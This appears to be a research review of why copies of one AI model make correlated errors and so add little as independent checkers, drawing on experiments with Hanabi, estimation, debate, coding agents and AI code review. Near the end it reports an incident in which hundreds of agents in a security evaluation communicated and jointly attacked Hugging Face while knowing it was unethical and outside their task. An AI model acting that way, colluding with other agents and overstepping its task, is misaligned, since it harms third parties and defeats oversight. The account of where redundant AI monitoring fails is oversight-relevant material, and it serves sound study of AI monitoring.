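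In Beaumaster and Schrater's version, each of four players has a hidden convention for interpreting hints. Under convention A, a hint about color means "play the newest of these cards" and a hint about number means "keep these cards". Under convention B, the meanings are swapped. A player who misreads a teammate's convention may give him a hint that is meant to save a card but that he takes as an instruction to play it. Three teammates observe each player, and any one who reads him correctly can usually save a card the team can't do without, so such cards are mostly lost when all three misread him.

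Beaumaster and Schrater gave five language models the record of the first two rounds of 250 games and asked them to identify each player's convention. Each model answered four times per game. The models supplied only these answers, which a program used to play the rest of the game. The table excludes about a quarter of the players, who had not received a hint, because the record held no evidence about their convention.

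| Three observers | Each observer right | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Worth this many independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
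| Different Claude models | 82.6% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |
| Different models, Claude and GPT | 79.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 1.63 |

A single observer's error rate fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11% with Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three observers misread a teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the observers' errors were independent, that chance would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. The effective number of checkers, shown in the last column, falls as the models get better.

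One copy of GPT-5.4-mini misreads about 32 of every 100 teammates, and adding two more copies corrects about 17 of those errors. One copy of Opus 5.5 misreads 11 or 12, and adding two more copies corrects only two or three. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a teammate, the other three copies did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Opus 5.5 is still the better choice with either one copy or three, but adding copies catches few of its remaining errors.

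More reasoning did not make the errors of different copies more independent. On 125 of the games, Opus 5.5 produced 13 times as much text per answer at maximum effort, but it still judged 86.9% of the teammates correctly, and three copies were worth 1.10 independent observers instead of 1.11. The remaining errors were apparently not due to carelessness.

### Copies, one shared answer and mixed teams

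Besides clone teams and mixed teams, Beaumaster and Schrater tried what they call a public team. The model answers once and everyone uses that answer, so three observers are equivalent to one.

The members of the mixed team of Claude models were all wrong about a teammate 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of Opus 5.5. The difference is about 11 of some 750 teammates, so chance may account for part of it. Adding GPT-5.4-mini left the rate at 7.5%. However, members of a mixed team individually misread about 17% of teammates on average, while Opus 5.5 misreads 11%. A mixed team is therefore better when one correct observer is enough, but worse when any wrong observer can do harm.

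Shared misreadings also lowered the scores. A team that ignored the conventions and gave only hints that were safe under either one scored 11 to 13 points, and a team that knew them all scored 18 to 20. Beaumaster and Schrater planted errors in the readings to measure the effect of shared errors. With five lives and readings that were right 70% of the time, a team whose observers made independent errors still got about a quarter of the possible gain over ignoring the conventions. When all the observers shared each error, the team scored lower than if it had ignored the conventions, even though each observer was just as accurate. Teams of language-model clones scored lower than they would have with independent errors in all 12 comparisons that used Claude models and two or more lives, though in six of them the difference could be chance.

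Shared errors can sometimes help. In another test, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 inferred the hidden preferences of twelve workers so that a coordinator could assign them to tasks. Haiku tended to give the same wrong label to workers who looked alike. The coordinator did better with those labels than it would have if Haiku had made the same kinds of mistake independently for each worker. Beaumaster and Schrater attribute the gain to which wrong labels occurred together.

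Beaumaster and Schrater therefore propose a test that combines how serious each error is, how errors interact, and how often they occur together. In repeated trials on the language-model teams, this test never approved a team that clearly did harm, while a rule based on accuracy approved at least one in every trial. These trials were easy because they had developed the test on the same kinds of team. On a different kind of system, the test made one clear mistake in 20 trials, while the accuracy rule made mistakes in 17 of them.

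The researchers wrote down 73 predictions before running their tests. Of these, 48 held and 21 failed. One that held was that copies of Claude models would fail together far more often than if their errors were independent. But the language-model results come from one family of prompts, and the members of each team never discussed the evidence. Observers who could discuss it might correct each other or persuade each other of the same mistake.

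### Does a mixed team help with other tasks?

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%, though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors. Part of the reason may be that the weaker models outvoted the best one, which can happen even if errors are independent.

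The Colombian test also shows why "at least one was right" can be misleading. On a law exam, a correct answer among the 15 helps only if someone knows which one to believe, and often most of the models were wrong. An observer in Hanabi, by contrast, can act alone on a correct reading of a teammate.

The most encouraging result for mixed teams comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), in which one model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem and several different models chose one by consensus. Across seven sets of problems, their choice was right more often than that of a single model acting as checker, by 1 to 27 percentage points. The paper attributes this to different models making less correlated errors.

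The Colombian result and the jury result may both be right, because the tasks differ. At least one of the jury's question sets came from a mathematics competition, where the answer is a number and there are hundreds of ways to get it wrong. Two models that make independent errors will rarely give the same wrong number, so agreement is good evidence that the answer is right. Models can more easily agree on a wrong answer when a legal question has only a few options and one tempting mistake.

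Mixing models improves averaged estimates, but only to a limited extent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors had a correlation of 0.906 between answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. By Kish's formula, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and 30 from different models to 1.65. With a correlation of 0.591, adding more models could never raise that number above 1.7.

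### People share errors too

Human checkers would also do worse than if their errors were independent. Beaumaster and Schrater analyzed three large sets of human judgments. In one, 2,571 people labeled what 10,000 small images showed. In another, 2,442 people judged which emotion an actor was portraying in each of 7,442 recorded clips. The third came from the Good Judgment Project, with 6,608 forecasters and 497 questions about world events.

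Three people were all wrong about the same image 39 times as often as independent people of the same accuracy would be. For the emotions and the forecasts, the ratio was 2.7. The ratio for images is probably so high because most of them were easy. People seldom mislabel a clear picture of a truck, so if their errors were independent, three people would almost never be wrong together. The few blurred images account for nearly all the joint errors.

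Higher accuracy among people also reduced shared errors less than it would have if their errors were independent. With independent errors, the chance that three people were all wrong would have fallen by a factor of 2.7 to 46 between the least and most accurate groups, depending on the set. It actually fell by a factor of 1.6 to 3.8. For the language models in Hanabi, the predicted factor was about 23 and the actual factor was 1.8.

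If their errors were independent, three forecasters from the most accurate tenth would all be wrong in 0.15% of cases, and so would three copies of Opus 5.5. In fact, the three forecasters were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, and the three copies were all wrong about 9.0% of hinted teammates. By the same formula, the three forecasters were worth about 1.6 independent ones, compared with 1.11 for Opus 5.5. This fits the idea that people with different lives share fewer mistakes than copies of one model, but the gap could also come from the questions, since forecasting an election and interpreting a hint are different tasks.

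The forecasters who saw each other's forecasts shared more errors, but those who had the same training did not. Copies of a model resemble forecasters on the same team in that they often read the same document or transcript. Reading the same text can't fully explain their shared errors, though, because the different Claude models also read the same transcript and failed together less often than copies of Opus 5.5.

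In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By Kish's formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

The contrast is probably overstated, because the human range comes from other studies that asked different questions. Forecasting errors also overlap because outcomes are uncertain, regardless of how forecasters think. Two forecasters who both give an even chance to something that then happens have made exactly the same error, even if each was as well informed as anyone could be. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions at the same time.

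### Why models share errors

Hard cases seem to be the largest cause of shared errors in the Hanabi results. Beaumaster and Schrater used item response theory to predict how often copies of a model would all be wrong if only a teammate's difficulty and the model's accuracy mattered. The predicted rate was 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. The actual rate was 3.5 times the independent rate for GPT-5.4-mini and 4.7 to 18.6 times for the Claude models.

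The remaining shared failures depended on the particular model and increased with its accuracy. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as difficulty and accuracy predicted, while GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 had no excess. The mixed teams had none either, so mixing the models removed the model-specific failures and left those due to shared difficulty. However, Jo and colleagues' objection applies here. Beaumaster and Schrater estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so anything that all five models had wrongly learned would look like a hard case.

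Similar training is the obvious explanation for errors specific to one model or developer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes trivia errors by DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight, three further answers from the same model all repeated the mistake in different words. The mistakes included crediting the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance. The sample is small, but this is how a team of copies of one model can unanimously confirm an error.

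Developers seldom publish what they trained their models on, so it is harder to show that similar text leads models from different developers to share errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, six of which all four got wrong. The study also reports that the models were confident when they chose the same wrong option, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The paper lists shared biases from training, common misconceptions and flaws in the questions as possible causes, and the data can't show which were responsible.

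Developers may also make models more alike in the later stages of training. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar errors was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions. They also looked at models with an unusual architecture and concluded that this might not be enough to make errors differ. However, Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture agreed more, while the Fermi estimates showed no clear extra correlation within a family of models. The effect of belonging to the same family seems to depend on the test.

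Copies of a model can also make the same error simply because they share a default answer. When a Hanabi teammate had received no hint, most of the models' answers were "A", the convention listed first in the instructions. Opus 5.5 gave this answer 89% of the time, and 69% of the time at maximum effort. A person with no evidence might also pick the first option, but three people would be less likely to all do so. When teammates without hints are included, all three copies were wrong about as often for Opus 5.5 (16.2%) as for GPT-5.4-mini (17.8%).

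Beaumaster and Schrater then swapped the definitions of A and B. The default mostly stayed with the letter, which shows it was a habit about labels. But for teammates who had received a hint, three copies were still worth only 1.08 to 1.51 observers, so the default doesn't explain those errors.

Models' preferences for certain answer letters can also mislead researchers. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, which might reveal a missing piece of knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern apart from overall skill was a preference for certain letters. The pattern followed the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it came mainly from one very small model. A team can easily reduce such errors by giving each copy of a model the options in a different order.

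Finally, the answer key may be wrong, in which case every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong in the same way. Wrong keys cause a larger share of the errors of more accurate models. If 2% of the keys are wrong and the models answer those questions correctly, wrong keys account for one fifteenth of the errors of a model that scores 70%, but two fifths of those of a model that scores 95%. This could partly explain why agreement between models rises with their accuracy.

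Flawed answer keys were not the main cause of the shared errors on the Fermi questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that an audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the average shared error by only 5.3%. Flawed keys can't explain the Hanabi results either, because the experimenters assigned the conventions themselves.

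### From quizzes to work with tools

Most of these measurements come from questions that a model answers in one go, and many of the models are old. The newest ones that scored résumés for Kim and colleagues, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, date from 2024. Copies of a model could make less similar errors when working as agents than when answering these questions, because agents can search documents and run programs, which gives them information that their weights don't contain. For example, two copies that run the same faulty program will both see it crash, whatever they had predicted. Copies may also take different routes through a long task and make different mistakes on the way.

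*SWE-Compass* (2025) sorted the failures of coding agents that ran on different models. Misunderstanding what the task required accounted for 30% to 34% of each model's failures, and incomplete solutions or unwanted side effects for 29% to 42%. A lack of technical knowledge accounted for only 5% to 8%. Multiple-choice tests mostly measure knowledge, so they may be a poor guide to the errors that matter most in software.

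Copies of a model may still fail to catch each other's errors. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can write a test based on the same misunderstanding, and its faulty program will pass. Inferring what a customer wants from a short description is also more like interpreting a Hanabi teammate than answering a law question. In Hanabi, copies of the most accurate model were the most likely to repeat each other's errors.

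Agents built on different models also fail in similar ways. *CrossSWE* (2026) tested them on tasks that require matching changes in several separate collections of code. The most common failure for every model was leaving the collections incompatible with each other, which accounted for 44% of the failures for GPT, 41% for Claude, 41% for GLM and 29% for DeepSeek. These figures don't show whether the models failed on the same tasks.

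To find out how many of one agent's errors another could catch, researchers need to know which tasks each agent failed. The records behind *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) cover 9,374 attempts by 19 coding agents running on 14 models, and almost all the agents attempted the same 500 programming tasks. Researchers can use these records to calculate how often two agents fail together and compare pairs that run on the same model with pairs that don't. They would also have to check the tests that decide whether an agent succeeded, because a test that rejects working code makes every agent fail together, just as a wrong answer key does.

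## Experiments with one model in several roles

A ship's plotter can catch an observer's error partly because he uses the same number for different work. Copies of one model learned the same things in training, but a developer can still give them different instructions or documents, or let them argue. If any of this gave the copies separate perspectives like those of a human crew, a team of them could catch errors that a single agent misses.

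### Thirty copies and one estimate

The simplest arrangement is to ask many copies of a model the same question and average their answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 open-weight models. The copies worked in teams of 2 to 30 and did not see one another's first answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate a hundred times too high or too low is off by two.

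If a model's answers to one question scatter around a value a hundred times too high, averaging thirty of them removes the scatter, but the result is still a hundred times too high. In the study, this shared error accounted for nearly all the variation in a typical model's errors, so a team of thirty reduced a single agent's error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth, thirty copies would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

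In one sense the copies were independent. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič allowed for a model's usual error on a question, the copies' remaining errors were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03). Similarly, Eckhardt and Lee's programmers never met but still failed together on the hard inputs. Keeping people apart can stop them from influencing each other, but these copies were already apart and still shared their model's usual errors.

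All 15 models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, with the change at about two million. This pattern explains a median of 17% of the common error, and a manager can't avoid it by switching to another of the 15 models.

### What discussion adds

In two further rounds, the agents saw their teammates' answers and could revise their own. In teams of five, disagreement fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, three or more of the five copies gave the same final number on at least half the questions.

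Averaging and debate barely reduced the error the agents shared. One agent was off by a factor of about 190 on average (Fortuna and Bertalanič capped errors at five orders of magnitude). Averaging five agents reduced this to about 178, and debate reduced it to about 171, at fifteen times the cost of asking one agent once. Debate improved the teams for eight models and made them worse for four.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also had agents revise after seeing only their own previous answer. These agents improved at least as much as those that saw their teammates' answers, but their disagreement roughly doubled. The small improvement therefore seems to come from answering again, while seeing other answers mainly produces agreement. Someone who reads only the final answers may take this near-unanimity for confirmation, although the answers are about as wrong as before.

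*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that debate does not consistently beat simple voting. It also notes that an agent can adopt a wrong answer from a peer.

### Different instructions and different models

Instructions can give agents different methods, like those of specialists in a crew. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent in a team of five different models its own template for breaking a problem into parts, and the team's error fell by 4.6%. But this was one of six changes to the instructions that they tested, which made a chance improvement more likely, and the evidence is too weak to establish the gain.

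In another version of the team, each agent listed the factors to multiply and a program did the arithmetic. The share of answers that were off by more than a hundredfold rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič think the models' mistakes came from choosing the wrong factors, not from the arithmetic, so the program couldn't correct them.

Making a model's choice of words more random is an easier way to get different answers. In four models, it more than quadrupled the disagreement between copies but changed the team's error by only about 1%. Disagreement doesn't bring an average closer to the truth if all the copies are still biased in the same direction.

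Mixing models helped more. A mixed team of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for clone teams of the same models, but it did not beat the clone team of its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič went through all 4,928 mixtures of two to five of their models, and none was clearly better than copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. A manager who knows which model is best should use it, but for one who doesn't know, a mixture gives some protection against picking a bad model.

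These results apply to fairly small models, with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off the models' extended reasoning and limited answers to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words). Larger models that reason at length might gain more from extra copies, although in the Hanabi experiments more reasoning hardly changed the value of three copies. Because of a software fault, some agents also saw garbled versions of their teammates' answers. Leaving out the affected clone teams didn't change the debate results, but the fault affected nearly a third of the mixed teams, so Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about debate between different models.

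### When different models read each other's solutions

Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, did test discussion between different models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of them recent. They worked on 11 optimization problems, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route through 100 cities. A program scored each solution, and a score of 0 is no better than a trivial solution while 1 matches the best known.

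The models had different strengths. Working alone, Claude scored 1.00 on packing circles and GPT-4o scored 0.52. Gemini scored 0.61 on a problem about sets of numbers, where the other two scored below 0.27. Excluding two problems on which every arrangement scored zero, each clone team scored zero on at least one problem, while the mixed team never did.

Ann and colleagues then compared agents that worked together with the same models working separately. The table shows the average change in score.

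| How the agents worked together | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent revised the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One solved, one reviewed, one repaired | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Two proposed and criticized each other, then one merged the results | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| One planned, others solved parts, one assembled them | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Three proposed separately, then one combined the results | +0.012 | +0.016 |

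Working together slightly helped copies of one model in the first three arrangements and hurt teams of different models. Ann and colleagues call this loss the interaction tax. They argue that an agent that reads a complete solution stays close to it instead of trying its own approach, so the team loses the variety that mixing models was meant to provide.

Their own measurements support this explanation only in part. They report that the average distance between agents' solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 after interaction, but according to their appendix, this happened in the arrangement in the last row, where performance did not suffer. In debate, the distance was 0.312, the same as between separate attempts by one model. Some of the loss may also come from a stricter comparison, because the best separate attempt by different models is already a strong solution and so is harder to improve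 on.

The benefit of mixing models depends heavily on one problem. In a further experiment on three problems, mixed teams scored 0.188 higher than clone teams. Without the problem that asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself, the gain fell to 0.014, which could easily be due to chance. On that problem, GPT-4o gave the same constant function on every run and scored 0.71, far above the others. Mixed teams did well there because one member reliably gave a good answer, and no member needed to notice another's error.

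*The Interaction Tax* also reports how strongly the models' scores correlated from run to run. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.38 to 0.50 on the circuit of 100 cities, 0.05 to 0.17 on the number sets, and −0.20 to −0.45 on designing drug-like molecules. Negative correlations would be Littlewood and Miller's best case, and very different from the leaderboard tests, where nearly all pairs of models shared errors.

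These correlations are unreliable, however. Most of the benchmark used only five runs per arrangement, so a correlation of −0.45 could easily arise by chance. Each model also solved the same problem in every run, so it is unclear what two models' runs with the same number have in common. On the leaderboards, both models in a pair answered the same thousands of questions, so we can tell which ones both got wrong. For a checker, the most convincing difference Ann and colleagues show between models is that each can solve problems the others can't.

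### Errors in the model's own answer

A second copy of a model might still be useful if the model is worse at seeing errors in its own work than in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Everything else was the same, so any difference came from whose error it appeared to be.

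Tsui defines a model's self-correction blind spot as the percentage by which its rate of reaching the right answer falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's and 21% of the time when the error is its own has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 21/60). The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without extended reasoning, and it appeared even with trivial questions such as the sum of one and one. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

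The models mostly had the knowledge they needed, since adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to the examples that developers use to teach models how to answer, which are usually polished answers without mistakes and corrections. Further training of one small model on 5,306 examples chosen for their false starts and corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which have learned from many such examples, had a small blind spot or none. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that better training doesn't explain why writing an error would make a model less able to see it.

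Tsui suggests that a team of agents could partly avoid the blind spot, because the second agent would see a colleague's output as somebody else's work. A team of clones would then gain a benefit like that of adding a second person, even though the checker knows nothing that the worker doesn't. But most of the errors in the main test were planted, and many were easy to see. Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them to the same models as coming from outside. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

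At that rate, a second copy stops at most about one in nine of the errors that get past the first. A checker with independent errors that misses one error in five would stop four in five. Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum for the share of errors that a model knows enough to catch, since it might catch more with better instructions. The rest may include errors that the model can't recognize in any position, and another copy wouldn't help with those.

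### When a second copy does catch errors

The best evidence for using a second copy of a model comes from two problems in *The Interaction Tax*, each with a rule that solutions must obey. One is to choose the most valuable set from 50 items without exceeding a weight limit. The other is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 100 with no three evenly spaced, as 10, 20 and 30 are. A program checks exactly whether a solution obeys the rule.

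Ann and colleagues ran Gemini 15 times on each of two problems under several arrangements. When it made eight separate attempts and kept the best, none of the 15 runs produced a valid solution to either problem. When the same model criticized and revised its own work, two runs were valid for the weight-limit problem and one for the number problem. With separate copies as solver, reviewer and repairer, seven runs were valid for the weight-limit problem and eleven for the number problem. The improvement over self-criticism is clear for the number problem but could be chance for the weight-limit problem. A team of copies did less well in a second set of ten runs per problem, with one valid solution for the weight-limit problem and six for the number problem.

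One model failed in all eight attempts, but a reviewer with the same weights often succeeded, so changing the model's role helped where repetition did not. But the reviewer's instructions included the program's score for the solution, which could show that something was wrong before the review began. In practice, a reviewer may have no such program and would then also have to decide whether there is an error.

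Ann and colleagues think criticism helps when a model can easily find the broken rule. A model can spot an overweight selection by adding up the weights, but to find three evenly spaced numbers it has to check many combinations. Debate between different models fits this account, since it produced valid solutions in all ten runs on the weight-limit problem and in none on the number problem. The team of copies doesn't fit, because its reviewer did better on the number problem, where the fault is supposed to be harder to find.

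On two problems without such a rule, the first round of review made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs. A reviewer asked for improvements will suggest some, even when the solution is better left alone. This is similar to the false alarms that a second human checker raises.

Copies also help when errors are random slips. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), agents updated a running number step by step, so each slip carried over into later steps. A single agent accumulated 1.77 times as much error as a team that reported to a central agent, and 1.69 times as much as a team in which all the agents communicated. If slips are independent, four agents should halve the error, and these teams came fairly close. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, thirty copies of gpt-oss-20b cut the error by 21.7% on a set of 15 questions about how many objects fit in a container, a far larger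 gain than the other models had. Answers from the same model varied most on this set.

A second copy of a model is therefore most likely to catch the first copy's error when the error would not have happened on another run, or when something outside the model, such as a test or an exact rule, exposes it. Software work often meets both conditions, provided the tests don't contain the same misunderstanding as the program.

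### What only one agent knows

Copies of a model can also have different perspectives because they have read different things. In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts everyone has point to a worse choice, and the facts that single members hold reveal the better one. Stasser and Titus's student groups usually missed the better choice because they mostly discussed what they all knew.

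*Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 such problems for language models by Li, Naito and Shirado. All the agents receive the same background, each also receives a private clue, and they must talk before they decide. *Consilience* presents existing methods for teams of agents as only partial solutions.

A related experiment in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) shows why voting can't solve these problems. Five agents choose between two candidates. They all read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also has private findings, which favor the stronger candidate by four to one for an informed agent and by two to one for everyone else.

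If one agent is informed, it counts five findings to four for the stronger candidate. Each of the others counts four to three for the weaker one, so the team votes four to one for the weaker candidate. Yet if no two private findings are the same, the team together has 13 findings for the stronger candidate and eight for the weaker. More copies of the uninformed agent would only enlarge the wrong majority, and the agents can get the answer right only by sharing what they know.

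In each round of this experiment, every agent made a public recommendation and could reveal one of its own findings. The researchers also asked each agent for its answer in private, to detect disagreement it hadn't shown. Discussion helped less when agents withheld their disagreement. When an agent does this, the others can't use its information.

This complicates the advice to keep agents apart. Agents checking the same evidence lose little by working separately, and they may copy each other's errors if they don't. But agents with different evidence have to communicate, preferably about the evidence itself, because a bare recommendation gives teammates no reason they could check.

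In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), some teams had one expert and others had expertise divided among several members. The teams consistently did worse than their best member, even when their instructions named the expert and told them to defer, but they matched or beat their average member. Fortuna and Bertalanič's mixtures gave much the same result without any discussion, so a team can do worse than its best member through either averaging or talking.

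A clone team can also fail because its members don't know what the others are doing. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one to five copies of the same model on 20 connected programming tasks. The median run failed four tests when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance and 19 when the agents divided the work among themselves. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote a teammate's finished work, or started on a part before the parts it depended on existed.

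Every copy could do every other copy's job, so their knowledge overlapped completely, but their horizon of observation was too narrow. On an aircraft carrier, the communications net lets people hear each other's work as it happens, whereas these agents learned about some of their teammates' work only after overwriting it. The overlap did let agents that chose their own tasks pick up work that a slow teammate had left. The experiment didn't test whether copies catch each other's mistakes, which Mieczkowski and colleagues leave to future work.

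### How errors spread through a team

When agents pass work to each other, an uncaught error can end up in everyone's work. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked what share of a team an error had reached as the agents worked. Errors spread quickly to the whole team when a central agent relayed the messages or when the agents had many connections, and more slowly when communication was decentralized.

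This seems to conflict with *Predictive Maps*, where a team with a central agent accumulated less error than an agent working alone. The two studies concern different errors. If one of four workers makes a random slip, the central agent also receives three better answers and can average out the slip. If the central agent has a wrong fact, it sends that fact to all four workers, who have no other source to check it against. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) reaches a more general version of this conclusion. In its model, the damage depends on where the error enters and whose output the team uses as the final answer, as well as on who communicates with whom.

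Builders can use this to decide where to put checks. An error in the lead agent's instructions deserves more attention than one in a single worker's report, but many teams review the workers' results instead. Ships have a similar weakness, because fewer people can recognize the plotter's mistakes than the observers'.

Copies of a model can share a bad decision as well as a wrong fact. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found a way to communicate during a security evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face. Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the others. At least one refused. One internal model accounted for most of the activity, and Greenblatt (2026) puts the share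 of a second model at roughly 5%, so the agents made far fewer separate judgments about whether to stop than their number suggests.

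## Who catches errors when people work with AI agents

A person can bring a separate judgment to a team of AI agents that are copies of one model. The scientist who directed the X-ray experiments described by Luthra and colleagues worked with such a team, whose agents all ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. The software kept every message, so the researchers could later trace who made errors and who noticed and repaired them.

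### Tracing errors at an X-ray beamline

The main sample was a film of tiny rods. Standing rods form a hexagonal pattern and lying rods form layers, and the two arrangements scatter X-rays differently. The team mapped where each arrangement occurred, using earlier measurements to decide where to measure next. The mapping took more than 50 hours of active work over three sessions, weeks apart. The agents wrote the code, and the scientist followed the results on plots.

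Afterward, Luthra and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, list the corrections in the messages, and it found 392. The table combines the three sessions and leaves out 36 corrections of errors that could not be traced to any message.

| Who made the error | Errors | Noticed by the one who made it | Noticed by the scientist | Noticed by the lead agent | Noticed by another specialist agent |
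|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | – | 14 | 5 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 | 27 | – | 75 |
| Specialist agent | 145 | 39 | 26 | 66 | 14 |

Depending on the session, 59–68% of corrections involved two or more participants, and 40–55% involved at least two agents. Agents made 335 of the errors in the table. Other agents noticed 155 of these and the scientist noticed 53.

Copies of one model therefore caught many of each other's errors at the beamline, although in Hanabi three copies were little more useful than one observer. The difference is probably due to the kind of error. The Hanabi copies all had to interpret the same transcript. At the beamline, 58% of the corrections concerned how the system was running, and another agent often had the file or log that settled the question. Between 32% and 41% of the corrections in each session needed no repair, because the error was only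 in what somebody had said.

The scientist made 21 errors, mostly slips, and the agents noticed 19 of them. When the scientist named the wrong data folder, the lead agent corrected it. The lead agent also spotted that a value the scientist gave was off by a factor of ten, and the analysis agent confirmed this. The analysis agent used a calibration sample to show that the scientist had given an inaccurate distance between the sample and the detector.

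The scientist, in turn, often noticed results that made no physical sense, such as orientations the software had fitted to data with no valid peaks. The scientist also saw that measurements had shifted toward the standing rods when they should have been on the lying ones, and the agents then found a bias in the way the program chose locations. In the third session, the measured points lay 0.05 millimeters apart, although the team had set the minimum step to 0.01. The lead agent had already confirmed the setting, but it had no effect. The scientist noticed this on a plot, and the agent that chose the locations corrected the program. Across the three sessions, the scientist made only one repair personally, so noticing these errors didn't depend on being able to fix the code. Knowing what result to expect was enough, as it can be for a ship's plotter.

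As in the ship studies, nobody had an answer key, so we can't calculate a catch rate. The list of corrections also mixes typos with errors that could have ruined a measurement. Luthra and colleagues checked whether the audit depended on which model ran it. Two OpenAI models confirmed 84% and 79% of the traced corrections, and a human annotator confirmed 18 of a sample of 21. If we count only the corrections that both OpenAI models confirmed, the share involving two or more participants is 58–70%, almost the same as before. But the study covered only one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform, and it had no comparison team with agents on different models.

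### When AI writes the code and reviews it

Software developers have a much longer record of checking each other's work. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which somebody else reviews before it is merged into the shared code. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of the Mozilla project found that 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in the approved changes. At Microsoft, only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect.

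According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

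Those bugs had got past every check in use at the time, so catching a third of them is a real gain. But Anthropic describes them as mistakes by its engineers, so the test seems to show how well Claude catches people's errors. Claude may be worse at catching the errors that remain now that it writes most of the code. The one-third figure also leaves out false alarms.

The effect on human reviewers is clearer at another company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached that target in the tenth month. By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before,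 automated review covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

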